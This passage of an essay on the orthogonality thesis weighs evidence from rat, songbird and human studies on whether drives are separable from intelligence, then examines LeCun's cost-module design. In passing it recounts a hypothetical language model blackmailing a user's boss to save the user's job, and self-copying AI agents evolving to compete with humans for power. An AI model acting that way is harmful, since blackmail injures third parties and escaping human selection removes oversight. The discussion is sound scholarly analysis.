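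More recent work has found hypothalamic circuits for other social drives in mice. Asterisk cites research from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on a circuit that makes isolation unpleasant and increases contact when mice are reunited. It also cites work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech on a circuit that controls mating by combining the animal's internal state with social contact. These studies show that the steering subsystem covers more than food and warmth, but they don't show that it contains anything as complicated as ambition or loyalty.

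### The rats and the salt lever

A more revealing experiment changed the drive after the animals had finished learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 female rats with small tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The liquid arrived whether or not the rats pressed the levers.

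The rats soon learned which liquid to expect with each lever. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of lever and liquid, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe salt shortage, which none of the rats had ever experienced. The next day the experimenters presented the levers again, at first without any liquid.

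The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Because no rat had yet tasted salt in its new condition, none could have learned that salt would now taste good.

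When the salty squirts resumed later that day, the rats mostly made the tongue movements that rats make in response to pleasant tastes. That night they drank about 21 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 in their normal state. After several days with free access to salt, they again found the lever mostly repellent.

The rats' memories of salt alone cannot explain this. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) distinguishes two ways an animal might predict reward. It could store a single running score for each cue, based on past outcomes. After 50 disgusting squirts, the salt lever's score would be strongly negative, and a change in the animal's body would not alter it. Or the animal could use a world model to work out what the lever leads to, and then consider how good that outcome is. But these rats had only ever found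 strong salt disgusting, so they had no memory of it being pleasant.

Dayan and Berridge compare the possible futures in a world model to a tree with values at its leaves. In this case, they write, "a new leaf would be required somehow to bud". They answer that the rat remembers which taste the lever signals, and that its current bodily state immediately gives that taste a new value.

Robinson and Berridge express the idea with a formula. If we leave out rewards further in the future, it comes to:

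attraction now = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the brain. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the rat responds according to the learned value alone. As an invented example, suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and salt shortage raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the attraction becomes +1 and the rat approaches the lever, even though the learned value is still −2.

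The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. Since the sugar lever became no more attractive, κ must have risen specifically for the salt lever. A brain could raise κ for that lever alone only if it knew which lever meant salt, and a stored score of −2 doesn't include that information. The rats must therefore have learned a fact about the world that was separate from how much they liked the salt. This knowledge first helped them avoid the lever, then drew them to it on another day, after a change that taught them nothing new.

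This is strong evidence that an animal's motives can change while its world model stays the same. However, in other experiments, rats newly short of salt had to taste it again before they would perform actions that obtained it. Robinson and Berridge suspect that their rats did better because they had a distinctive cue in front of them. A new drive may therefore immediately change what attracts an animal but not what it plans to do. The rats' behaviour also hardly counts as planning, since the lever was not salty and pressing it had never produced any salt.

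Salt may also be an unusual case. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports a more general principle from the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested that a food cue motivates a hungry animal much more than a full one because the cue interacts with the animal's current state. But hunger usually increases the appeal of food the animal already likes. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* notes that, as far as its authors know, salt is the only food that bodily need can turn from a punishment into a reward.

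### What the cell atlases add

If the steering subsystem holds most of the brain's innate instructions, we might expect it to contain many specialised kinds of cell. A learning system could work with fewer, because experience would supply the detail. Two large surveys of the mouse brain, both published in December 2023, let us test this. In each, the researchers recorded which genes were active in millions of individual cells and grouped cells with similar gene activity into clusters, as an estimate of cell types.

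*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The pallium, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, had only a moderate number, even though it is 4 to 15 times as large as the other major structures and the team sampled far more of its cells. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) used a different method to sort nearly 4.4 million cell nuclei into 4,998 clusters. Diversity was greatest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem.

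Asterisk counts the second of these atlases as support for Byrnes, reasoning that much of evolution's innovation seems to have occurred in the steering subsystem. Yao and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the lower part of the brain mainly handles survival, including feeding and reproduction, and that its many dedicated cell types have changed little during evolution. They think the upper part mainly handles adaptation and cognition, and that its cell types have diversified more quickly.

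The atlases fit Byrnes's theory, but they would also fit many others. The brainstem controls breathing, heartbeat, posture and eye movements, which may all need specialised cells that have nothing to do with reward. The number of cell types in a region also does not show how much it learns. The cerebellum, which Byrnes thinks learns from scratch, has few types, as he would expect, but a region with many types could still change with experience.

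At a finer scale, however, Yao and colleagues found more clusters in individual areas of the cortex than in many of the small nuclei of the hypothalamus and brainstem. These lower regions have high totals partly because they contain so many nuclei, each with its own few types. Their clusters also resemble one another more closely than the fewer clusters in the upper regions do.

The boundary between the two subsystems is also blurred. Cells at the front of the hypothalamus closely resemble cells in parts of the amygdala and pallidum, so the atlas places them all in one neighbourhood. This makes it harder to justify assigning the whole amygdala to the learning subsystem. Yao and colleagues also warn that some clusters may not be true cell types, and that their survey may have missed some types in the midbrain and hindbrain. Any missing types would probably make the lower regions look even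 more diverse, so they don't threaten the main result. But the result is better evidence that evolution specified these regions in detail than that it did so to set goals.

### Loops and shared networks

The brain's wiring is harder to reconcile with a neat division between drives and intelligence. Signals travel from the cortex to the striatum, through the pallidum to the thalamus, and back to the cortex. Many such loops run side by side, and they appear to help select thoughts as well as movements. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain connect with the striatum and influence which of its connections grow stronger. When someone decides whether to have another drink, the cortex, striatum and midbrain are all involved at the same time, and a brain scan would not show desire in one part and deliberation in another.

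Something similar happened in the salt experiment. Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active, in 21 other rats. When rats that were short of salt saw the salt lever, Fos rose about seventeenfold in one part of the nucleus accumbens, which belongs to the striatum. It rose by more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons are, and by more than 550 per cent in part of the prefrontal cortex. An increase in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex might have been due to chance. A shortage of salt without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer places.

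The body's need and the learned cue together affected areas on both sides of Byrnes's line. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found the same combined effect in dopamine neurons. These neurons became less active than usual when rats with enough salt tasted a salty solution, but in rats that lacked salt, they responded to it even more strongly than they had to sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reports that salt hunger also alters responses to salt in the hindbrain and striatum. The desire for salt is therefore unlikely to be located in a single part of the brain.

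In *On the relationship between emotion and cognition* (2008), the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues from findings like these that complex behaviour depends on changing combinations of brain areas, none of which should be classified as purely emotional or purely cognitive. The amygdala, for example, affects what we notice and remember as well as what we fear, while parts of the prefrontal cortex combine information about a task with information about reward. Pessoa thinks such areas are so closely connected that it is misleading to treat emotion and cognition as separate systems that occasionally influence each other.

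Pessoa's argument is a serious problem for Hawkins. If adult thinking always involves areas that also carry information about reward, a scientist could not obtain a neutral reasoner by keeping only the neocortex. The argument is less of a problem for Byrnes, who already places the amygdala, striatum and prefrontal cortex together in the learning subsystem and expects them to be closely connected.

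Brain areas that are active together may still contribute in different ways. In the salt experiment, areas throughout the brain became active together, but the experimenters had changed only the body's apparent need for salt, not what the rats knew about the levers. An experiment that changes one factor can separate causes that a record of brain activity would show together. Pessoa is probably right that emotion and cognition share networks, but those networks can still have innate inputs that influence what an animal wants.

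### Reward, learned value and the world model

Much of this disagreement comes from using "motivation" for several things at once. In Byrnes's example, somebody who wants to get out of debt has to understand debt, which requires knowledge of money, banks and the law. This knowledge belongs to the world model, which Byrnes thinks the brain stores in connections within the cortex. The person also has to find the thought of being out of debt attractive. That is a learned value, which he thinks the brain stores in different connections, mainly in the striatum. The person learned this value through innate reward, perhaps for safety or for the good opinion of others, and Byrnes attributes that reward to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

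| | The salt-deprived rat | The person in debt | Main location, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | This lever means a very salty taste | What debt is and how to repay it | Cortex |
| Learned value | This lever is bad | Being out of debt would be good | Striatum |
| Source of reward | Salt is good when the body lacks it | Safety and approval are good | Hypothalamus and brainstem |

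Byrnes regards it as almost logically necessary that the source of reward is separate from the learning process. A system that learns entirely from scratch has no basis for treating making friends as good and being attacked by lions as bad, rather than the reverse, so something outside the learning process has to settle that. The argument is persuasive, but only for a system that does start from scratch. If the cortex had a few preferences built in, they would not need to come from anywhere else. The argument also does not show where in the brain the source of reward is, which is why the experiments matter.

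There is fairly good evidence that innate reward is separate from the other two. Switching on hunger cells made well-fed mice eat, rats without a cortex still wanted to play, and a simulated shortage of salt changed what rats sought without changing what they knew. None of these experiments tested a complicated human motive, but together they make it very likely that circuits outside the cortex determine much of what mammals find rewarding.

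There is also good evidence that learned value and the world model are distinct, though more as two kinds of information than as two places in the brain. The rats needed to know that the lever meant salt, which is different from having learned to dislike the lever. But Byrnes himself says that the connections in the cortex and the striatum are very closely linked. Many researchers also think that the orbitofrontal cortex, which is part of the cortex, represents how valuable expected outcomes are. It is therefore doubtful that the cortex contains only the world model and the striatum only learned values.

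### Where adult motives are

Byrnes has described a puzzle that any theory of separate drives must solve. Most people would like to be popular. The cortex can work out whether somebody is popular, but if it is only a general learner, nothing in it makes popularity desirable. The innate circuits might supply the desire, but they are too simple to detect popularity. One reader took this as a possible reason to reject separate modules altogether. Byrnes replied that failing to see immediately how the brain does something is not much evidence against a theory of how it does so.

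Byrnes's own solution relies on parts of the learning subsystem that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, tears or a sense that things are going well. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. His hypothalamus contains no concept of a scientist. But over the years, his Thought Assessors have learned which kinds of thought tend to come before an innate reaction to disapproval, so those thoughts can now set off the reaction. Byrnes supposes there are hundreds or even thousands of these assessors.

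Laughter may develop in the same way. A baby laughs when it is tickled, which involves a hint of danger in an otherwise safe situation. As the child grows up, an assessor could learn to recognise more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, until the adult laughs at an awkward remark in a meeting. Researchers have found circuits involved in laughter in tickled rats, but the rest of this account is largely conjecture. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

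Even if the details are wrong, some such arrangement seems necessary, and it makes the separation less complete. The best-studied example is the young songbird, which memorises an older tutor's song and practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, the bird's dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether a note comes closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a possible mate instead of practising alone, its error signals weaken.

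A songbird's urge to copy a tutor is innate, but the song itself is learned, so the bird must use something it has learned to calculate its reward. What rewards the bird depends on its innate circuits, the stored song and its social setting. The source of reward can therefore be distinct from the learning machinery and still depend on it.

Human motives depend on learning even more. Hawkins gives evidence against his own view in a section of his book on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, which he thinks is a good thing. A man on a diet who refuses a slice of cake may be an example. If the neocortex were only a map, it would contain no motive for thwarting the old brain. The man refuses because he has come to value his health or appearance, and this learned value is strong enough to compete with his hunger. It may have grown out of innate rewards, but it does not depend on a new signal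 from the hypothalamus each time someone offers him cake.

For this reason, an adult's final goals are spread across several parts of the brain. Somebody who wants justice for its own sake has a concept of justice that depends largely on the cortex, a learned attraction to it that probably depends on the striatum among other areas, and innate social reactions that helped to create the attraction. If a surgeon could change only the innate reactions, the person might go on wanting justice for years. The salt experiment suggests that wants closely tied to the body's current state would change at once, but it gives no reason to expect all the others to change.

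The first premise is therefore true of the source of reward but not of motivation as a whole. Innate circuits separate from most of the learning machinery seem to determine much of what an animal first finds good or bad. But the motives that develop from there are part of what the learning machinery learns. Hawkins could fairly say that a newly built, untrained neocortex would have no desire for food or power, but not that the same is true of an exact copy of an adult's cortex and striatum, since the copy might include many of that adult's ambitions.

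This weaker premise can still support the reversal argument, but only if different sources of reward would lead a learner to different final goals over a lifetime of experience.

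## Can intelligence develop without drives to guide it?

The third premise of the reversal argument is that someone could vary an agent's motives and leave its capability intact. A separate source of reward in the brain doesn't establish this. A learner might need drives to become intelligent, and what it learned might still reflect those drives even if they were later removed. Similarly, builders support a stone arch with a separate wooden frame until the last stone is in place. They then take the frame away, but the stones would have fallen without it, and the arch keeps the frame's curve.

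### Learning which thoughts to think

Byrnes was once enthusiastic about the idea of an AI that only predicts, in effect a cortex with no reward signal. It would answer questions without wanting anything. He lost that enthusiasm partly because he came to doubt that such an AI could be very competent.

His doubt concerns how a learner improves its own thinking. One method is to compare predictions with what happens and weaken the ones that fail. This works well for learning where food is or how a sentence will end, but it doesn't work for predictions that make themselves true. If the thought "I will move my arm" moves the arm, the prediction will be right every time, whether or not moving the arm was a good idea.

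Decisions about what to think have the same feature. Suppose a mathematician is stuck on a proof. She could predict that she will now split the problem into cases, or that she will now look for a counterexample. Either prediction comes true if she acts on it, so she can't learn from its accuracy which approach was better. She needs a signal that one of them brought her closer to a proof. Byrnes thinks reward provides this signal and strengthens useful habits such as breaking a problem down, brainstorming and giving up on dead ends. Some answers come to mind without these habits, but the answers to hard problems usually don't.

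A goal's value also has to spread to thoughts that seem barely related to it. Byrnes imagines a robot building a colony on Mars. It needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. The simple circuit that supplies the robot's reward contains no information about lubricants. But when the robot sees that the oxygen machine would help the colony, the thought of the machine acquires some value, and then so do the thoughts of the gear and the lubricant. Without these learned values, the robot would have no reason to prefer a promising idea about lubricants to a useless one, or to think about lubricants at all.

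Byrnes allowed that a system might manage without rewards, and language models are an obvious test. Developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which gives them a lot of knowledge. However, the people who wrote the text had rewards and mostly published the arguments that worked, so a model that imitates their writing can pick up their habits of thought. Developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which strengthens the responses that people prefer. Language models therefore show how much a system can learn from prediction, but not that anything could have learned to reason well if nobody had ever found one thought more rewarding than another.

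If Byrnes is right, that is a bigger problem for Hawkins's view than for Bostrom's. Hawkins's map without motives might store knowledge well but be poor at solving problems. The possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis requires only that rewards for strange goals can also teach a system to think. The Mars example doesn't depend on the colony being a sensible goal, since a robot that wanted to cover Mars in paperclips would also need lubricants.

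The claim that a capable machine can be given any goal with equal ease is more open to challenge, because some goals would provide little useful feedback during training. A machine that earns a reward for every paperclip gets frequent feedback about what works. A machine rewarded only when a forest matures in 300 years would get its feedback too late to learn from it. Its engineers would have to invent substitute rewards for the early stages, such as one for each healthy seedling, and the machine might end up caring about seedlings. A strange goal can be easier to train for than a familiar one, since counting paperclips is easier than measuring whether a society is flourishing. But if some goals provide much less useful feedback than others, they are not all equally easy to train a capable machine to pursue.

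### What a paperclip machine never learns

Drives can also affect capability by determining what a learner finds out. In the earlier example of three plans for a piece of land, the machine's model correctly predicted the results of every plan. Suppose instead that the machine has to learn from experience and has only ever wanted paperclips. It has used plan A whenever it could and plan C when it couldn't, so it knows both well. It could tell that plan B makes no paperclips, so it has never tried B and has had no reason to check its guess that B would grow three trees.

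| Plan | True result (paperclips, trees) | Machine's prediction | Predicted score when only trees count | True score when only trees count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | (0, 3) | 3 | 10 |
| C | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

The mistake does no harm as long as the machine's goal is paperclips. Then someone changes its weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so that only trees count. The machine compares predicted scores of 0, 3 and 6, chooses plan C, and gets six trees when it could have had ten. It now achieves only 60 per cent of what is possible, although its arithmetic and its model have not changed.

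A machine that always picks the plan with the highest predicted score also won't correct this mistake. Plan C produces exactly the six trees it predicted, so it gets no evidence of an error and keeps choosing C. To discover the error, it has to try plan B, which it predicts will grow only three trees. A machine that sometimes explores will find that B grows ten, correct its model and choose B from then on. Over 100 similar plots of land, the machine that never explores grows 600 trees, while one that tries B at the start grows 1,000. If there is only one plot, exploration may come too late to help.

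Some new goals would not expose the mistake. If the machine values both paperclips and trees, B is the best plan only when it values a tree at more than one and a half paperclips. Otherwise, the machine chooses correctly despite its wrong prediction.

Changing a system's goal can therefore make it less capable, even when its model includes everything the new goal requires. This affects the no-extra-cost reading if retraining an existing system is the cheapest way to build a new one. But a capable tree-growing machine is still possible, because a machine built to grow trees from the start would have tried plan B early. It might then have estimated poorly how many paperclips plan A makes.

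Exploration restores the lost trees, and one source of exploration in animals is curiosity. Curiosity is probably one of the few drives that Byrnes considers necessary. This need for curiosity limits how freely motives can vary, but only mildly, because a machine would benefit from curiosity whether it wanted trees, paperclips or almost anything else. The exceptions are goals such as knowing as little as possible.

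Curiosity that helps intelligence develop might also become a lasting goal. A child who enjoys finding things out may become a scientist who values discovery for its own sake, and a machine rewarded for exploring might end up valuing knowledge as well as paperclips. It might then be difficult to train a machine to value only paperclips. This would narrow the range of final goals somewhat, but a superintelligence devoted to paperclips and research would give little support to people who reject the orthogonality thesis.

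### Damasio's patients

The best-known human evidence that good reasoning depends on emotion comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* reports that these patients scored adequately on typical neuropsychological tests but functioned poorly socially. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, such patients keep average intelligence and memory but make everyday decisions that don't seem to serve their long-term interests.

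Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out well or badly, the body reacts, for example with a faster heartbeat or sweating. When a similar choice comes up later, some of this reaction returns and steers the person towards or away from it. On this view, the patients could still reason about their options but had lost the signals that would have steered them away from the bad ones.

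To test this, Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others designed the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing how many draws there will be. Every card wins the player some money, but some also carry a loss.

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of the ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
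| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

*Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) recounts that healthy players and patients both began by preferring decks A and B, which had larger wins. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D, but the patients stayed with the losing decks. The experimenters also measured tiny changes in sweating through the skin's electrical conductance. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* explains that the patients reacted to wins and losses but did not develop the advance reaction that would have distinguished the good decks from the bad ones. Bechara's team concluded that unconscious feelings guide healthy people before they know which decks are good.

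Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that conclusion in 2004. They suspected that the healthy players knew more than the experimenters' vague, open-ended questions had revealed. Maia and McClelland had 20 healthy people play the game with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its average result. Players who answered the detailed questions showed early on that they knew which decks were good, and their choices were consistent with this knowledge, so they might not have needed a hunch. This was a simpler explanation of how healthy people play, but Maia and McClelland did not show that Damasio's was false, because they tested no patients and measured no skin responses.

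Chiu and colleagues reanalysed these data and found a problem for both sides. Players who followed the original procedure drew an average of 27 cards from deck B, compared with about 14 from deck A, 31 from C and 28 from D. The differences between B, C and D could have been due to chance. Decks A and B lose the same amount in the long run, so players with good long-term judgement should have avoided both, whether they relied on feelings or knowledge. Chiu and colleagues think the players liked deck B because nine in ten of its cards win. If healthy people choose a losing deck this often, choosing it is weak evidence of brain damage.

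Critics have also attacked the role Damasio gives to the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, finds the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions "rather overwhelming". According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, Damasio's defenders reply that none of the objections is fatal and that other kinds of data support the somatic marker hypothesis. They also say that somatic markers need not be unconscious or replace reasoning.

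The clinical observation is better supported than the theory, but it is mixed evidence for the reversal argument. The patients kept the kind of intelligence that tests measure, which suggests that this kind doesn't constantly depend on emotional signals. They became worse at finding good means to their ends, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. But they had learned with a full set of drives until the injury, and the damage was to part of the cortex, which belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem. Their difficulties suggest what happens when an adult can no longer use learned values properly, but they don't show how a mind would develop if it had never had drives.

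The patients were also trying to win money, but they played badly, and they would presumably have had similar trouble with any other goal that required weighing uncertain gains and losses. A short program could play the game well without a body or feelings. It could draw ten cards from each deck, work out the average result and stay with one of the better decks. If the payoffs repeated every ten cards, it would break even over the first 40 cards and gain $1,500 over the remaining 60. The program needs some number to maximise, but it would play just as well if the decks paid out in paperclips. Damasio's patients are therefore evidence against the idea that a capable agent could value nothing, but not against any of the three readings of the orthogonality thesis.

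### Too much to think about

An agent in the real world has far too many options to try them all, as a gambler with four decks can. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel bases his case against the orthogonality thesis on this difficulty in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He calls it the frame problem, a term from early AI research, and uses it to mean that no agent can examine every sequence of events that might matter.

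Even chess has too many possible games to search completely. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. If a language model chose a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words by checking every combination, it would have to consider 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers, too many for even much faster computers to check.

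Heylighen argues that organisms cope with the many possibilities they face because their values act as "relevance filters". A bat's echolocation sorts the world into insects to catch, obstacles to avoid and empty space. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, but it is also a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. In both cases, the animal evaluates things as it perceives them, rather than first building a neutral picture of the world. An intelligence without values could not decide what to ignore and would be overwhelmed.

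Heylighen thinks that a machine with one overriding goal would struggle nearly as much as a machine with no drives. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider rust, termites, tree roots, nesting birds and meteorites, as well as the interactions between its solutions. For example, replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but increase the risk of rust. Because the list is endless, he concludes that the machine could never carry out the plans that people worry about.

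Heylighen is right that a capable agent needs something to tell it what is relevant, but an agent can learn this from a single goal. AlphaZero could not search every possible chess game, so it learned which moves deserved attention from a reward that depended only on the game's result. With a different reward, it would have learned to notice different moves. Heylighen might answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, where he accepts that computing power helps a great deal. But people pursue single aims in the open world without listing every obstacle. The owner of a paperclip factory can make a lot of money without planning for a meteorite strike. A machine that used rules of thumb would not make as many paperclips as possible, but it could still make enough to be dangerous.

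The argument also rests on a confusion between needing some values and needing particular ones. What an animal has to notice depends on what it needs, so a bat's filter is no use to a cow. Heylighen's own account of evolution therefore suggests that different goals produce different filters. He gives no reason to think that only filters suited to human-like goals could support high intelligence, so the argument does not refute the possibility reading.

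The frame problem is a greater threat to the reading of the orthogonality thesis on which an unusual goal makes an intelligent system no harder to build. Human writing contains a sense of what matters to people, and a system trained on it picks up that sense with almost no extra work. A machine with a goal no human has ever pursued might have to learn what was relevant by slow trial and error. How much harder this would make the machine to build depends on the goal. Much of what humans know about metallurgy, transport and persuasion would be as relevant to a paperclip machine as to people.

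### Mitchell on inseparable minds

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the separation more broadly. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) criticises the idea of a "pure intelligence" independent of emotion and of bodily needs such as food and sleep. She directs part of this criticism at Bostrom and Russell. In her view, nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating rationality from the emotions and cultural biases that shape our thinking and objectives.

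Mitchell's evidence comes mainly from research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. The brain structures that control thinking are richly connected to those that control sensing and movement. Many abstract concepts also seem to rest on physical ones, as when we say that we have grasped an idea. Mitchell describes human intelligence as a strongly integrated system that includes desires, a sense of self and common sense, and says it is not at all clear that anyone could separate these attributes.

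This evidence is about humans, whose parts could be closely integrated without that being the only way to build an intelligent system. Mitchell herself lists the extent to which the various aspects of cognition can be disentangled as an open question. Language models also pose a difficulty for the stronger claims about embodiment. They don't have bodies, yet Heylighen, a critic of the orthogonality thesis, describes their answers as virtually indistinguishable from those of an intelligent human with very deep and broad expertise.

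Integration doesn't prevent goals from varying either. Monks and embezzlers presumably all have desires, a sense of self and common sense.

*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* suggests that the two were talking past each other in a public debate. On this reading, Russell used "intelligent" for systems that can flexibly influence the future in service of many goals, while Mitchell used it for something closer to a friendly kind of aliveness. If that is what she means, her claim may be true, but it leaves open whether people could build something powerful that was intelligent only in Russell's sense.

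Mitchell's (2019) more useful claim is her prediction that engineers would not easily insert objectives into a generally intelligent machine, because its objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it became embedded in human society. She repeats the point in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, saying that a machine's goals would have to come from its own "social and cultural upbringing".

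If she is right, the no-extra-cost reading is hard to defend. No society raises its members to want paperclips above all else, so engineers would have to create a very peculiar upbringing to produce a machine that does. The likelihood reading is also weaker if the machines people actually build are brought up decently. The possibility reading is unaffected, because it doesn't require that anyone could install a goal directly.

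### Values without drives

LeCun, Zador, Hawkins and Pinker are reassured by the claim that intelligence is separate from drives, but someone who rejects that claim can't be reassured for the same reason. If every capable system must have values, the skeptic has to explain why the machine's values will be harmless. Mitchell answers that common sense and social judgement would temper whatever the machine was trying to do, so a good deal would depend on how it was trained.

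Heylighen has a more detailed answer, which depends on distinguishing values from drives. He defines values as systematic preferences, and traces drives to organisms' need to keep producing and repairing themselves to stay alive. An animal that runs short of water will go a long way to find some. If the electricity fails in a data centre, the AI stops and does nothing to get the power back. It has never had to struggle to survive, so Heylighen thinks it has no urge to survive or to defeat its rivals.

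Language models do have values in Heylighen's sense, because they learn them from human writing. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly say that it is wrong, because that is how people usually continue such a sentence. Heylighen thinks a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never suggest using human flesh as raw material, even if it knew how to do so. Human feedback then rewards the model for being useful, which in his view makes it more likely to flatter people than to dominate them. He concludes that language models have "acquired preferences" but no drives of their own.

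This position is consistent, and it is closer to LeCun and Zador's than it first appears. Heylighen denies that intelligence can be separated from values, but he agrees with them that it can be separated from the drives of evolved animals. He says that a human-like capacity for reasoning doesn't imply a human-like desire for power. His defence also has some force, because a system that learns from people's writing starts with a great deal of information about what people consider decent, and by default it will often act on it.

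It is less clear why a model would absorb only our good values. Heylighen expects texts to condemn murder and theft, and most do. But he also writes that history is full of coups, poisonings and fights for power, and people have written at length about those too, often admiring the winners. A model trained to continue human texts would learn how ambitious people think, even without an evolved ambition of its own. Whether it then acts on that knowledge depends on its later training and on the situation, and only experiments on actual models can settle that.

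Heylighen's description of language models also supports part of the thesis he rejects. He says their goals come from their users, and that different prompts can produce answers that seem to imply inconsistent values. If so, the same knowledge can serve many different purposes. He recognises that terrorists and hackers may ask for help, that developers have to train models to refuse, and that people sometimes get round this training. Developers would need to do much less of this training if knowledge and good values were inseparable.

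An AI without drives could also use harmful means to reach an ordinary end. Heylighen argues that a language model chooses each step because it is plausible in the context, not because it serves one overriding goal. Yet he gives the example of a model that tries to save its user's job by finding incriminating information about the user's boss and using it for blackmail. The model needs no urge to dominate anyone to do this, only an aim to help its user. Heylighen expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongdoing with guardrails. They may succeed, but safety would then depend on their skill rather than on the nature of intelligence.

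Heylighen qualifies his reassurance at the end of the paper. He warns that if people let AI agents copy themselves, and the copies varied, selection might favour those that spread best. The agents could then evolve values that conflict with ours and compete with us for electricity, and their intelligence would make them much more dangerous than an ordinary computer virus. Heylighen thus concedes that a highly intelligent system could have goals very different from human ones if something other than usefulness to humans had shaped it. His case is therefore stronger as an argument about today's language models than about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

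## What follows when an AI system's objective is a separate component?

In the brain, the source of reward is intertwined with the learning it guides. Engineers can deliberately separate the two, and LeCun, one of the scientists who find the separation reassuring, has published a design that does so. If the first two premises of the reversal argument hold anywhere, they should hold for a machine whose motives come from a single, identifiable component that its makers can specify as they like.

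### LeCun's design

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) sketches a proposal for a machine made of six modules. He expects the details to take many years to work out and calls one of the modules "the most mysterious".

The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the machine's sensors. The actor proposes actions, and the world model predicts how they would change that state. The cost module assigns each actual or predicted state a single number that measures the machine's "discomfort". A short-term memory records states and their costs. The configurator, which is poorly understood, sets up the other five modules for the task at hand.

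The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed: engineers write it and no learning changes it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) quotes LeCun as saying that this is where "basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside". His examples include pain, hunger (a low battery), curiosity, an urge to stand up in a robot with legs, and pleasure at the sight of human joy. The other part, the critic, learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on. According to Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, changes in the critic also model the influence of culture, norms and other people. The total cost of a state s is the sum of the two:

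C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC ("trainable cost") is the critic. Both are weighted sums of smaller terms, each of which gives the machine one behavioural drive. The configurator sets the weights.

To plan, the machine first estimates the present state, and the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module scores each of them. The machine then adjusts the actions to lower the total score, repeating this until further changes make little difference. It carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and repeats the process. Control engineers have planned in much the same way for decades, usually with a model that people wrote, but LeCun's machine would learn its own.

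Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife across a room where a child is playing, and it compares two routes.

| Route | Energy used | Knife near a person | Critic's estimate of later costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the child | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Round the table | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The robot goes round the table. If an engineer deletes the term for knives near people, the totals become 3 for walking past the child and 6 for going round the table, so the robot walks past the child. If the engineer instead changes the term from 9 to −9, the total for walking past the child becomes −6, and the robot chooses that route by a wider margin. The robot's predictions about the room are the same in all three cases.

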